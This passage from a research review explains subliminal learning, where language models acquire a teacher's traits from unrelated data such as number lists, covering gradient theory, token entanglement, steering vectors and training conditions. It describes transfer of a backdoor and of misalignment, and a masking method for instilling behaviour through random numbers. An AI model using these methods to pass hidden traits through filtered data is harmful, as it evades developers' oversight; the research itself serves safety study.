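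$$\Delta z \approx c\,M M^T r, \qquad M = W_z K W_h^T,$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. The inner product of $\Delta z$ with $r$ is $c\,|M^T r|^2$, again a square. On average over the classes, the student's scores move with the teacher's correction or not at all.

The formula contains the auxiliary head, so it also predicts what limits the transfer. With only a few auxiliary outputs, $W_h$ lets through only a few directions of the hidden values. Li and colleagues confirmed this in a network with a single hidden layer of 100 units. Accuracy rose steeply as the number of auxiliary outputs increased from 1 to 10, then levelled off, peaking at about 83%. Strong transfer also requires a large kernel, which needs inputs that excite many hidden units in many combinations. Random noise did better than real digit images, and a constant grey image transferred little or nothing.

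With 20 auxiliary outputs, students that shared the teacher's starting point reached 75.2% accuracy, compared with 9.5% for students whose teacher had a different one. Training only the auxiliary head, with the hidden layers frozen, left accuracy at the untrained network's 8.4%, so the transfer must depend on training the hidden layers.

Over many training steps, the form $M M^T$ no longer holds exactly. Li and colleagues split each change into a part that keeps this form, a part due to the drift of the weights during training, and interference from the teacher's other training images. They assume the last two are noise that averages out. This assumption fits the weak but persistent alignment that Kitkana and Arora measured, though the algebra doesn't prove it.

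They also tried different kinds of prompt on Qwen2.5-7B, with a cat-loving teacher. Students named cats in 90.8% of answers after training on numbers, 63.1% after training on replies to strings of random words, and 34.3% after training on answers to medical questions. The baseline was 3.2%. This order matches the prediction that less structured inputs transfer more of the trait. But the three data sets also differ in other ways, such as answer length and how much freedom the teacher has in writing the answers, so the result only modestly supports the kernel account.

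### When only the output heads match

Li and colleagues' different-start experiment changed the hidden layers and both heads at once. Brockers and colleagues changed these parts one at a time in a similar digit classifier. Surprisingly, giving the student new random hidden layers weakened the transfer but did not end it, provided there were enough auxiliary outputs. A new auxiliary head weakened it much more, and a new class head reduced accuracy to chance in every case.

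The class head matters so much because the student never trains it. Even if the student's hidden values match the teacher's exactly, a random class head amounts to a random labelling of the digits, and Brockers and colleagues prove that its average accuracy equals that of guessing.

The auxiliary head works like a fixed set of measurements of the hidden values. If teacher and student share this head, the student can match the teacher's auxiliary outputs only by producing similar hidden values, whatever its starting weights. The most favourable set-up had 500 auxiliary outputs for 256 hidden values, enough to determine the hidden values completely. The student started with its own random hidden layers, the researchers froze the relevant shared heads, and training used 5 million noise images. The student reached 96.82% accuracy, compared with the teacher's 96.86%.

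Transfer also worked when the teacher was an ordinary network and the student was a convolutional one (which scans an image with small filters), as long as the two had similar numbers of weights. A student with very wide layers did badly because it memorised the noise images instead of learning a rule that carried over to digits.

A shared starting point wasn't always enough. When Brockers and colleagues made the last hidden layer very wide in both models, transfer collapsed even though all the starting weights were the same. Training had pushed the student's auxiliary head in random directions, so it no longer mapped the hidden layer to outputs in the same way as the teacher's. Freezing that head made transfer decline much more slowly.

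None of this contradicts the theorem, which concerns the direction of the student's first training step. With enough outputs and data, a student can reach the teacher's hidden values regardless of its starting weights, but the two networks must then share a way of reading those values.

It is less clear whether this applies to language models, which have one output head for the whole vocabulary, so the same matrix produces "owl" and "547". Brockers and colleagues suggest that the tokens in the training data act as the auxiliary head and the tokens that express the trait act as the class head. Two models fine-tuned from the same base would then match on both. Some experiments have measured transfer between different bases, which is harder to explain this way when the models have different vocabularies and therefore no common head.

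### From the theorem to language models

In the most common experiment, the teacher has a system prompt but the same weights as the student, so $D_T$ is zero and the theorem does not apply directly. It can apply indirectly if the prompt acts much like a steering vector, as Blank and colleagues argue, because that vector can take the place of $D_T$.

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) study that case in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*. They add a known vector to a teacher and have it write lists of numbers. A student, with all its weights frozen, then learns its own vector from those lists. The cosine between the two vectors measures how much of the trait has transferred.

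A language model's outputs are probabilities, so $J^T J$ becomes

$$F = \text{average of } J^T\big(\text{diag}(p) - p p^T\big)J,$$

where $p$ holds the model's next-token probabilities. The first step points along $F$ times the teacher's vector, and its inner product with that vector is still never negative. Its direction can be badly off, though, just as the displacement $(1,0)$ in the two-weight example produced a step along $(1,2)$. In the experiments the first step was poorly aligned with the trait, and it made almost no difference whether the student learned from sampled tokens or from the teacher's full probabilities.

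Many steps can correct the distortion. Some directions in the vector affect number tokens strongly and others only faintly. After $k$ steps of size $\eta$, a student trained on full probabilities has recovered a share

$$1 - (1 - \eta\lambda)^k$$

of the teacher's vector along a direction of strength $\lambda$, so the strong directions arrive first. With 500 number lists and 10,000 steps, Chen and colleagues measured a recovery of 99% in the strongest group of directions and 77% in the faintest.

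Sampled text differs because any particular data set contains chance errors, even though sampled tokens are right on average. The slow process that restores the faint directions also magnifies those errors. With 500 lists, the student's error was lowest after 100 steps and then grew, while with 8,000 lists it was lowest after 880 steps. More text thus lets the student train for longer before noise increases its error. Fresh answers to the same 500 prompts helped as much as new prompts did, which suggests that the large data sets in these experiments serve mainly to average out sampling errors. Chen and colleagues have not shown that the same holds when a student trains with LoRA or changes all its weights.

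The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent. Blank and colleagues found that it failed to transfer the trait to language models trained with LoRA, because a few weights with very large gradients dominated every step. Transfer needed an adaptive optimizer such as Adam, which rescales the step for each weight, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't hold for Adam. Suppose the teacher in the two-weight example had moved by $(1, -0.6)$. Its output on the input $(1,2)$ is then $-0.2$. A plain gradient step lowers both of the student's weights, the second twice as much as the first, and its inner product with the teacher's move is slightly positive. Adam's first step lowers both weights by the same amount, which makes the inner product negative. Transfer can still happen without the guarantee, as it did in Kitkana and Arora's digit experiments, which also used Adam.

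Even where the theorem holds, it gives only the sign of the effect, not its size. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, tried to predict the size from the cosine between the student's first step and the teacher's displacement. In the digit classifier, the cosine ranked cases almost perfectly by how much transferred (rank correlation about 0.95). For preferences expressed by a single token in pretrained language models, it predicted transfer no better than chance in Qwen. In another model family it correlated with transfer, but changing it did not change how much of the preference the student acquired.

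## What carries the trait inside unrelated data

The gradient theorem applies to almost any training data, so it doesn't identify which features of a number list carry a preference for owls, or what training changes inside the student. Some proposed explanations involve particular tokens in the data, while others involve the change the student learns or accidental structure in the weights.

### Token entanglement

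An early answer comes from Zur, Loftus and colleagues, in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, a blog post from 2025. It starts with how a language model chooses a token. The model's last layer produces a list of a few thousand values, $h$, and every token in the vocabulary has an output vector $u$ of the same length. The inner product $u \cdot h$ is the token's score, and a higher score means a higher probability. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, far more than there are dimensions, so their vectors can't all be perpendicular. If the model favours "owl" by shifting $h$ by $\delta$ times the vector for "owl", the score of any other token $n$ changes by

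$$\delta\, u_n \cdot u_{\text{owl}}.$$

When a model becomes more likely to output "owl", it also becomes more likely to output a number whose vector happens to point in a similar direction. Zur and colleagues call such pairs entangled, and their main example is "owl" and "087".

In a made-up model with two dimensions, "owl" has the vector $(1, 0)$, "087" has $(0.6, 0.8)$ and "412" has $(-0.6, 0.8)$. A shift of 2 along the vector for "owl" raises the score of "owl" by 2 and that of "087" by 1.2, and lowers that of "412" by 1.2. Probabilities depend exponentially on scores, so the ratio of the probability of "087" to that of "412" grows about elevenfold. The inner product of two vectors is the same in either order, so training that favours "087" also favours "owl". On this account, a teacher that favours owls writes "087" too often, and training a student to predict "087" makes it favour "owl"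 as a side effect.

To find entangled numbers, Zur and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B to love an animal, asked for its favourite animal, and noted which numbers had the highest probability as the answer. They then used these numbers to change the model's preference without training it. A system prompt beginning "You love the number 23" raised its preference for cats from 1% to 90%. This method, which they call subliminal prompting, worked for 12 of 18 animals, while subliminal learning worked for 7. Both worked for bears, cats and penguins, and both failed for bulls, dogs and lions. For most animals, the entangled numbers also appeared more often in lists from a teacher that preferred that animal than in lists from other teachers.

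In one test of this idea, Madl trained a student from a teacher with a favourite number, masking that number during training. Madl then replaced the number's output vector in the student with substitutes that overlapped to different degrees with the vectors of neighbouring tokens. The more a substitute overlapped, the more the student favoured the number, up to the point where the substitute was nearly indistinguishable from its neighbours. In students trained on number lists, entanglement contributed but was not the main carrier.

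Entanglement is hard to measure because some tokenizers store a three-digit number as one token and others split it up. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) compared 18 animals with 1,110 numbers. In two Qwen models, the link between animals and numbers appeared reversed, but the reversal disappeared when the comparison used only numbers of the same length.

The main objection to entanglement is that students can acquire a trait without it. Entangled numbers usually have low probability, so Zur and colleagues stopped a GPT-4.1 nano teacher from writing any token with a probability below 5%. Transfer of the owl preference fell from 60% to about 28%, which left almost half of it unexplained. Later papers describe a stronger test by Simon Schrodi and colleagues in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2026). According to Blank and colleagues, they excluded entangled tokens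 from the training data and students still acquired the trait. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, add that the transfer did not need random sampling by the teacher. Without random sampling, a teacher always writes its most likely token, so improbable numbers don't enter the training data.

A link between two tokens also explains too little of what students do. If training only raised the score of "cat", a student should also name cats more often as its least favourite animal, but Blank and colleagues report that it never does. They also trained students on numbers from teachers with a distinctive way of speaking. The student of a teacher that spoke like a pirate described its typical day as "plundering, drinking, map-reading". The student of a haiku-loving teacher answered a question about gardens with a three-line poem, which raising the score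 of one word would not produce.

### Divergence tokens

Schrodi and colleagues proposed that the signal lies instead in divergence tokens, which occur at the few positions where teachers with different biases would continue differently. Most tokens in a number list are nearly the same whatever the teacher's bias. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) explains that the prompt usually constrains the next token, but at some positions several continuations are about equally plausible, so a slight bias can decide between them.

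Suppose a list has reached "654, 823" and the requested format calls for a comma. Every teacher writes the comma. For the next number, the model without a system prompt might give its two most likely options, 571 and 298, probabilities of 3.1% and 3.0%. A system prompt about owls can reverse their order by moving each figure just a tenth of a percentage point, and a teacher that always picks its most likely token will then write 298.

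Nief and colleagues report that masking these tokens during training eliminated the transfer in Schrodi's experiments, which is strong evidence that the transfer depends on them. Their role also helps explain how a trait can pass without random sampling, because a reversed order changes which token the teacher ranks first.

The teacher's sampling method still matters, but its effect depends on the trait. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, a preference for cats passed best when the teacher always chose its most likely token, while a preference for eagles passed better with more random sampling. They suggest that this depends on the teacher's confidence at divergence tokens. A confident teacher produces the digit that reveals its bias every time, but if the bias is spread over several digits, only varied samples will reveal it. They have not tested this explanation directly.

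The divergence account locates the signal but doesn't explain why choosing 298 over 571 should give a student a preference for owls. Particular positions may also matter less in some models, since *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found that small Pythia students acquired much of a preference from number frequencies alone.

### Steering vector distillation

As a language model processes text, it keeps a long list of values, called the residual stream, at each token position. Every layer adds to this list, and a steering vector is an extra set of values added to it. Blank and colleagues claim that a system prompt about cats affects the teacher largely as a steering vector would, and that a student trained on the numbers the teacher generates learns a similar vector.

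To extract the teacher's vector, they run the original model on number prompts $x$ twice, once with the system prompt about cats and once with a neutral one. They record the residual stream $h_0$ at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and average the difference:

$$v_T = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_0(s_{\text{cat}}, x) - h_0(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big].$$

For the student's vector, they use the neutral system prompt both times and compare the trained student with the original model:

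$$v_S = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_S(s_{\text{neutral}}, x) - h_0(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big].$$

The prompts are identical here, so any difference comes from training. Over the first thousand steps, the student's shift pointed increasingly in the direction of $v_T$. In a control student, the cosine between the shift and $v_T$ stayed at about 0.1.

Alignment alone would not show that the vectors do anything, so the researchers also added and removed them in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B:

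| Question | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the teacher's vector enough? | Drop the system prompt and add $v_T$ while the model writes numbers | Students acquire the trait |
| Does the teacher need it? | Keep the system prompt but remove $v_T$ while the model writes numbers | Almost no transfer |
| Is the student's vector enough? | Add $v_S$ to the original model | The model shows the trait much more often |
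| Does the student need it? | Undo the student's change along $v_S$ | More than half of the trait disappears |

In the last test, simply deleting everything along $v_S$ might have put the student in a state that it never normally reaches. The researchers therefore replaced only that component with the original model's. If $\hat v$ is $v_S$ scaled to length 1, the new residual stream is

$$h' = h_S - \big[(h_S - h_0)\cdot \hat v\big]\,\hat v.$$

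The student keeps everything else it learned. Blank and colleagues got similar results when teachers wrote code or paraphrased ordinary text instead of generating numbers, and with a teacher that had acquired its trait by fine-tuning.

These are good causal tests, but they do not show that one vector accounts for the whole trait. The student in the last test kept a substantial part of its trait. The researchers also chose the layer and strength separately for each intervention. For Qwen's teacher, for example, they tripled the vector from layer 23 to show that it was enough to produce the trait, but used the vector from layer 20 at normal strength to show that the trait depended on it.

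The vector account also predicts which traits will pass. For 16 animals, Blank and colleagues measured how often the original Qwen model named the animal when steered with $v_T$, and how often a trained student named it. The two rates had a correlation of 0.752. Steering never worked for the four animals that did not transfer to students. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found a similar correlation (0.796) among 102 Pythia teachers that all preferred dogs, but steerability added almost no predictive power after controlling for how strongly each teacher preferred them. That study varied the teacher and kept the animal fixed, so steerability may still help to predict which animals transfer.

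### Why a vector can travel in numbers

A vector extracted with a prompt about cats, when added to the model, makes it mention whiskers, which any reader would connect with cats. The vector may also make 571 slightly more likely than 298, for reasons specific to that model's weights. Filtering the data removes the mentions of whiskers but leaves the unusual choice of numbers. A student with the same weights can imitate those numbers by learning the vector that produced them, and it then acquires the liking for cats as well.

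If so, students should learn even vectors that have no meaning, and they do. Blank and colleagues steered teachers with random vectors and with vectors for traits such as happiness or Shakespearean speech. Every student came to resemble its steered teacher internally, but its behaviour showed a recognisable trait only when the vector could induce that trait in the original model. Vectors for baby talk and Gen-Z slang, which barely affected their teachers, did little to the students' speech.

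The account may also explain why transfer between different models is usually weak. Blank and colleagues extracted vectors for ten animals and emotions in Qwen and in another model, OLMo-3-7B, and tested whether steering a model with its own vector made it better at predicting a text. Steering helped most reliably when the same model had written the text. It made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers, so training an OLMo student on a Qwen teacher's numbers should do little to teach it the matching vector. With two versions of OLMo-3, one for ordinary chat and one for long reasoning, steering helped whichever version wrote the text and whichever predicted it.

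Steering vectors do not explain the digit classifier that learned from noise. A fixed vector added to the last hidden layer changes the class scores by the same amounts for every image. It could make the network answer "7" more often, but it couldn't help the network tell a 7 from a 2. A vector added at an earlier layer could have slightly more varied effects, but it would be very unlikely to make random layers recognize digits. The classifier must have learned more than a constant shift, as did the language model that learned to imitate a random network in Dubiński and colleagues' experiment.

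### Do students of prompted teachers learn a vector?

Hadley and Gultepe raise the most direct objection to the vector account. Using Gemma 2B and Llama-3.1-8B, they made some teachers with system prompts and others with steering vectors, then looked at what training had added to the students' residual streams. The student of a cat-steered teacher had learned a shift that closely matched the teacher's vector, with a sharp peak at the layer where they had steered the teacher. The student of a prompted teacher showed no such peak, though its preference for cats had grown at least as much.

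That comparison may miss what prompted students learned. Hadley and Gultepe built their cat vector from requests of the form "Tell me about cats", not from the prompted teacher's system prompt. A student could have learned a different vector, closer to the effect of that system prompt.

Hadley and Gultepe therefore also froze all the student's weights and trained a single vector on the number lists, without assuming its direction. The vector transferred the preference more strongly than LoRA training did when the numbers came from a steered teacher, but it did not transfer the preference reliably when they came from a prompted teacher. They argue that one vector cannot adequately capture the effects of a system prompt, which changes activations at every layer and alters what the model attends to.

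This result counts against the broad claim that subliminal learning always means learning one vector, because prompted teachers are the standard case. But it doesn't refute the causal tests in Qwen. Hadley and Gultepe trained their vector at one layer, while Blank and colleagues added the student's vector at every layer. The two groups also used different models.

Other studies mostly support the view that students learn a simple shift. Morgulis and Hewitt found that when a teacher is steered with a vector, the vector partly reappears in the student at the same layers. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) also trained students on number lists, but started from models that handle both text and images. An image generator that used such a student to read its prompts drew the student's preferred animal more often. Much of the shift in how the student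 represented images was the same for every input, as it would be if a steering vector had been added. The generator did not pick up preferences for colours or styles.

Nief and colleagues found that this shift can depend on the context. They switched a trained student's LoRA adapter on and off at individual tokens. Most of the preference survived when the adapter was on only at the word "Qwen" in the default system prompt, and it almost disappeared when the adapter was on everywhere except there. At LoRA ranks below 64, the strongest single direction of the learned weight change alone recovered most of the effect.

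Nief and colleagues then copied internal values from a trained student into the original model, which had a different system prompt and no adapter. This reproduced the preference when they did it at many positions in the text, but not at the last token before the answer. They infer that later attention layers must process the signal before it can affect the answer. A familiar word in the prompt thus seems to activate a vector that can also work from other positions. This fits Blank and colleagues' account if the student's vector doesn't have to be present in every context.

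### Adding noise to the weights

None of these accounts explains why a teacher's preference for cats should affect the numbers it writes. The connection could be meaningful, for example if a cat-loving teacher wrote more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. Or it could be an accident of the weights, caused by random initialization or by the model representing more concepts than it has dimensions.

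Hadley and Gultepe tried to separate these possibilities by adding random noise to every affected weight matrix $W$:

$$W \leftarrow W + \sigma\,\text{std}(W)\,\varepsilon.$$

Here $\text{std}(W)$ is the spread of the matrix's values, $\varepsilon$ is a matrix of independent random numbers from a normal distribution, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. The experiment used the strongest noise that still let the models follow instructions, with $\sigma$ at 0.10 for Gemma and 0.15 for Llama. Llama's attention weights had to be left without noise. The same noisy copy then served as both teacher and student.

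Adding noise increased the students' gain in preference by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama, across ten random seeds. The noise itself barely changed which animals the models preferred before training. A stronger transfer would be expected if accidental connections carried the trait, because noise adds more of them. If meaningful connections carried it, noise should have obscured them and weakened the transfer.

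This surprising result favours accidental connections, but it comes from one version of one experiment. It shows that accidental connections can carry a trait when researchers add them, but not that they carry most of it in an ordinary model. The noise may also have made the student easier to influence, and a test that uses the same noisy weights for both models can't distinguish that effect from a stronger signal in the data. Hadley and Gultepe acknowledge that they have not established noise as the driving factor.

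They also suggest that a teacher turns a preference into numbers almost as a random network would, so number lists from a teacher that loves tigers need not resemble those from one that loves lions. That seems too strong, because related traits had similar effects in Zhao and Zhong's experiments. Accidental connections between traits and numbers can still produce this similarity. If the vectors for "lion" and "tiger" point in nearly the same direction, they have similar inner products with every number's vector, however arbitrary those products are.

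### Random numbers without a teacher

Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, removed the biased teacher altogether. Their training data consist of about 20,000 requests to continue a list of numbers, and a computer's random number generator supplied every reply, with each number from 0 to 999 equally likely. The method has four steps:

1. They train a copy of Llama-3.2-1B on all the random numbers.
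2. For each number in the replies, they estimate whether training on it pushes this student toward answering "elephant" when asked for its favourite animal.
3. They mask the most anti-elephant numbers. The numbers stay in the text, but the training no longer rewards the model for predicting them.
4. They train a fresh copy of the original model on the masked data.

The estimate in step 2 is the inner product $g_i \cdot q$. Here $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on one number, and $q$ is the gradient of the loss on the answer "elephant" minus the average gradient for 16 other animals. If the inner product is positive, a small training step on the number also makes "elephant" more likely relative to the other animals.

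The original model named elephants in 17% of its answers. After training with the most anti-elephant 27% of the numbers masked, it named them in 80%. Masking the most pro-elephant 27% instead reduced the rate to almost zero, and masking numbers at random left it about the same. With other animals, the first method raised the rate from 2% to 54% for cats and from 4% to 45% for wolves, but only to 6 to 8% for snakes, dragons and orangutans.

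Many numbers contributed to the elephant preference, rather than just a few. When Long and Paulo masked one tenth of the ranking at a time, the elephant rate rose steadily from 1% with the most pro-elephant tenth masked to 50% with the most anti-elephant tenth masked. This differs from the view that a few divergence tokens are decisive, but it doesn't contradict Schrodi's experiments, in which a biased teacher determined which tokens diverged.

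The preference for elephants came from the mask, not from the random numbers. Long and Paulo chose the mask using the model's own response to "elephant", so their ranking took the place of a teacher. Strictly speaking, this is covert influence rather than subliminal learning, because there is no teacher whose trait the student could acquire. The result shows that links between numbers and animals exist in a model that has never been trained on a biased teacher's outputs, and that an ordinary training run can exploit them.

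The most useful numbers varied between models, even those trained by the same recipe with different random seeds and data orders, as one would expect if these links were accidents of training. The most useful numbers also changed as the student trained. When the researchers ranked the numbers with the original model instead of the student from step 1, masking the anti-elephant ones raised the rate only to between 25% and 28%. A fixed list of entangled pairs taken from the original model would therefore miss most of the effect. The method worked best in models that store a multi-digit number as one token. Long and Paulo say they are unsure why it works.

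### How the accounts fit together

Divergence tokens and steering vectors answer different questions, so both accounts can be right. Divergence tokens are about where the signal sits in the data, while steering vectors are about what the student learns from it. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, try to connect the two. They score each reply $r$ to a prompt $p$ by how much more likely it is under the biased system prompt than under $K$ neutral ones:

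$$G(p,r) = \log P(r \mid s_{\text{biased}}, p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log P(r \mid s_k, p).$$

The score is a sum over tokens. A comma that every teacher would write adds almost nothing to it, while a number that the bias made more likely raises it. Individual replies can score below zero, but the average over the biased teacher's own replies can't, because it equals an average Kullback–Leibler divergence. Liu and colleagues argue that replies with positive scores tend to push the student toward the trait, and that these small pushes add up.

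At the start of training, a reply's score correlated only weakly with how much a single training step on it pushed the student (0.05 to 0.27). The researchers then sorted the replies into ten groups by score and trained a separate student on each group. After 200 steps, a group's average score correlated strongly with how far its student had drifted (0.77 to 0.85). Part of this increase comes from comparing group averages, which are less noisy than single replies.

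The drift also seems to affect behaviour. When Liu and colleagues penalised it during training, the share of malicious answers from students of a misaligned teacher fell from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the training task. But higher-scoring replies clearly produced more of the trait only in Qwen. In Llama, only the top-scoring group of replies gave an advantage for owls, and the share of malicious answers hardly differed between groups.

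In this chain, a shift toward owls changes numbers because of accidental structure in the weights. One such accident is entanglement in the output vocabulary, which the evidence supports as a partial explanation. The accounts conflict over prompted teachers, since Blank and colleagues find that one vector explains most of the effect, while Hadley and Gultepe could not train one that works. Training a vector at every layer of Qwen, directly on a prompted teacher's numbers, would help settle which is right.

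## Which conditions the transfer needs

Researchers have variously claimed that subliminal learning requires LoRA, an adaptive optimizer, tens of thousands of examples, or a teacher and student with the same base model. The last claim is the most plausible if the connection between owls and numbers is an accident of one model's weights. One clear case of transfer without a condition shows that the condition isn't strictly necessary, though it may still determine whether the effect is large enough to notice. This section covers training settings first because a badly chosen setting can make two models look unable to pass on traits.

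### Adapter rank

Nief and colleagues call the effect a LoRA artifact because it depended on the LoRA rank and did not occur with full fine-tuning, which puts no limit on rank. In Qwen2.5-7B, transfer rose with rank and then fell. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64.

The experiments that found the inverted U had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, at every rank. Feng and colleagues reproduced the inverted U under these conditions and found that training at the lowest ranks had barely changed the student, because those ranks need much larger steps. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily up to rank 256 for cats, owls, dogs and dolphins. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats in 87% of its answers,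 compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

Several animal preferences that had seemed unable to transfer also did so after tuning. At rank 1, preferences for kangaroos, frogs and rabbits all transferred strongly, but only within a narrow range of learning rates. A preference for leopards still didn't transfer reliably.

For each rank, Feng and colleagues kept the learning rate whose student showed the trait most, after excluding students that had stopped writing coherently. That is the right choice for finding out whether transfer is possible, but a developer would more likely choose the rate whose student best predicts held-out data. With that rule, the cat and dolphin traits still transferred best at low ranks, while the owl and dog traits transferred little at any rank.

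Why would a smaller adapter pick up more of the trait? Feng and colleagues suspected that low rank matters because it is a form of regularization, meaning anything in training that favours simpler changes to the model. They tested this by leaving the rank high and adding a penalty instead. After every training step, an L2 penalty shrinks each adapter weight $\theta$ by a small fraction,

$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\eta\gamma)\,\theta,$$

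where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ the strength of the penalty. An L1 penalty moves each weight toward zero by a fixed amount, so small weights vanish altogether.

When trained on 10,000 number lists without a penalty, a rank-128 student never named cats. It named them in 78% of its answers with an L2 penalty and 80% with an L1 penalty, compared with 62% for an ordinary rank-8 student. The L2 penalty also reduced the student's weight change to little more than one direction per matrix, and that direction accounted for nearly all of the preference. This is consistent with the view that such students learn something close to a steering vector, since adding one vector is about the simplest change that would explain the teacher's numbers.

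More data had a similar effect. With 10,000 lists, students with ranks of 32 and above barely acquired the preference for cats. With 500,000, students of every tested rank acquired it strongly, as did fully fine-tuned students. For dogs, full fine-tuning needed a million lists. Subliminal learning can therefore occur without LoRA, although LoRA greatly reduces the data it needs. Full fine-tuning also spread the weight changes over far more directions than low-rank training did, so the transfer doesn't require a low-rank change either.

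Transfer also depends on how the teacher is given its preference. When Feng and colleagues used a steering vector instead of a system prompt, full fine-tuning on only 10,000 lists transferred the preference, and rank made almost no difference among LoRA students.

The lowest rank isn't always best. Feng and colleagues repeated the backdoor experiment in which a model answers in French when a question contains a female name. The backdoor transferred best at ranks 3 to 8, and full fine-tuning failed at every learning rate, even though those students matched the teacher's probabilities on numbers just as well. In the digit classifier that trains on noise, accuracy rose with rank up to about 16. But when the researchers restricted the teacher's weight change to rank 1, high-rank students did worst, as they do with animal preferences. Feng and colleagues propose that transfer is strongest when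 the student has enough directions to represent the trait but few extra. This is a reasonable guess, though the backdoor result comes from a single teacher, and the best student rank may reflect the rank of that teacher's adapter.

### The prompt around the numbers

A mismatch between training and testing can hide a trait that the student has learned, as happened when the test omitted Qwen's default system prompt and wolf answers dropped. Nief and colleagues also trained students with a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT. At rank 8, these students named wolves in 97.9% of their answers when tested with the same prompt, but in 0.9% when tested with Qwen's default prompt. Calling the model Claude also strengthened the effect, which peaked at 75.8%. A system prompt of nonsense sentences produced almost no transfer.

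These differences are large, but transfer doesn't require a system prompt. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, by Tang, Anand and Paulo, reports transfer in plain base models, which have no system prompt and no chat format. The teachers generated their numbers by continuing lists that began with 10 to 20 random examples. When Tang and colleagues removed those examples from the student's training prompts, transfer fell by about half on average. The examples can't carry the trait themselves, since they are random and the control students' prompts included them too. Students apparently learn more from a teacher's numbers when those numbers appear in their original context.

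### The optimizer

Blank and colleagues argue that language models need an adaptive optimizer such as Adam for subliminal learning. In their experiments, plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) did not transfer the trait, even when it fitted the numbers about as well.

To find out what Adam contributes, researchers ran it for one pass through the data, saved the scaling it had given each weight, and then trained a new student by SGD with those scalings fixed. The trait passed to the student, and it also passed when they froze the tenth of the weights with the largest gradients and gave all the others one common scale. The second result weakens the claim that adaptive scaling is necessary. The weights with the largest gradients may simply force SGD to use a step too small for the rest.

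If so, a much larger learning rate might be enough, provided that training stays stable. Tang and colleagues found this in Pythia-160M, where SGD with LoRA transferred preferences for dogs and lions at least as strongly as AdamW, a common variant of Adam, but SGD's best learning rate was several hundred times higher. With full fine-tuning, SGD transferred both preferences more weakly than with LoRA, and AdamW transferred neither at any of eight learning rates.

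Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a learning rate of 3 for SGD and 0.0002 for AdamW. Over the same 4,500 steps, a rank-8 student trained with SGD acquired the preference for cats from 100,000 different lists, but not from 10,000 lists repeated 30 times. A student trained with AdamW did acquire it from the repeated lists. Nief and colleagues also report transfer with SGD.

Blank and colleagues report that they could not replicate a concurrent SGD result. The amount of data may explain some of the disagreement, since they normally used 10,000 lists. It can't explain all of it, because Tang and colleagues also used 10,000, although with a far smaller model, fine-tuned teachers and 20 passes through the data. Transfer has succeeded without an adaptive optimizer several times, in different models, so one isn't necessary, but it makes transfer much easier with ordinary settings and modest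 data.

### Why so many examples

A student may need tens of thousands of number lists to acquire a preference for owls, even though that preference can be stated in one sentence. Chen and colleagues consider two explanations. A small data set might contain too little information about the trait, or it might contain enough but with too much noise from the random choice of each number.

Soft labels can show whether students have too few contexts or too few sampled answers, because they remove the random choice of answer but keep the same text. In experiments where the trait was a known steering vector, students trained on soft labels recovered the teacher's vector almost exactly from a few hundred lists. Students trained on hard labels remained well short of that even with tens of thousands of lists. A few hundred lists therefore contain enough contexts to identify the vector, so the hard-label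 students must have too few sampled answers.

Training on sampled text magnifies chance errors as it recovers the vector's faint directions. If the steering vector affects number tokens with strength $\lambda$ along a given direction, and the teacher's component along that direction is $\delta$, then the signal in the gradient is $\lambda\delta$. The sampling error, averaged over $N$ independent tokens, has a variance of about $\lambda/N$.

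To recover $\delta$ itself, training must in effect divide by $\lambda$, which divides the error as well. If training has so far recovered a share $a$ of the component, the expected squared error is about

$$(1-a)^2\delta^2 + \frac{a^2}{\lambda N}.$$

The first term is what the student has yet to learn, and it shrinks as $a$ approaches 1, while the second term is noise and grows. Chen and colleagues call this a noisy inverse problem.

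Suppose the teacher's component is 1 in two directions, one with strength 1 and the other with strength 0.001. A student that trains until $a$ is close to 1 needs about 100 tokens to reduce its typical error in the strong direction to 0.1, and about 100,000 tokens to do the same in the faint direction. The small data set does contain the faint direction, but the student can't distinguish it from chance.

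This explains why longer training on a small data set can make the student worse. With 500 lists, the hard-label student's average squared error relative to the teacher's vector had risen to 2.76 by step 1,000. A student that had learned nothing would have an error of 1. The soft-label student kept improving over the same period.

Chen and colleagues also tried to undo the distortion. They estimated the strength of every direction from ordinary number lists and partly divided the first gradient by it, which brought the gradient much closer to the teacher's vector for all five animals. They used the teacher's vector to choose the amount of correction, so this tests the theory but can't be used to discover an unknown trait. A comparison of two models gave the theory weaker support. Gemma-2-9B students recovered their teachers' vectors less well than Qwen students did, and more of Gemma's trait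 vectors lay in faint directions.

The account is based on students that learn only one vector, but results from ordinary fine-tuning also support it. Feng and colleagues found that high-rank students picked up less of the preference from 40 passes over 10,000 lists than from two passes over 25,800. Repeating the same lists repeats their chance errors, while new lists average them out. Low rank and penalties may also help by leaving the student less freedom to fit those errors, though Chen and colleagues haven't tested this.

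### Models with part of their history in common

The shared base is harder to test than the other conditions because two models can share any or all of their random starting weights, their pretraining text and the order in which they saw it. Tang and colleagues varied these separately, mostly in Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million weights, and its published variants. Some variants began with the same random weights but saw the text in a different order, and others differed in both.

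A teacher and student fully share a base only if both were made from the same trained model. Two models trained separately from the same random initialization already have different weights when fine-tuning begins, so the gradient theorem doesn't apply to them.

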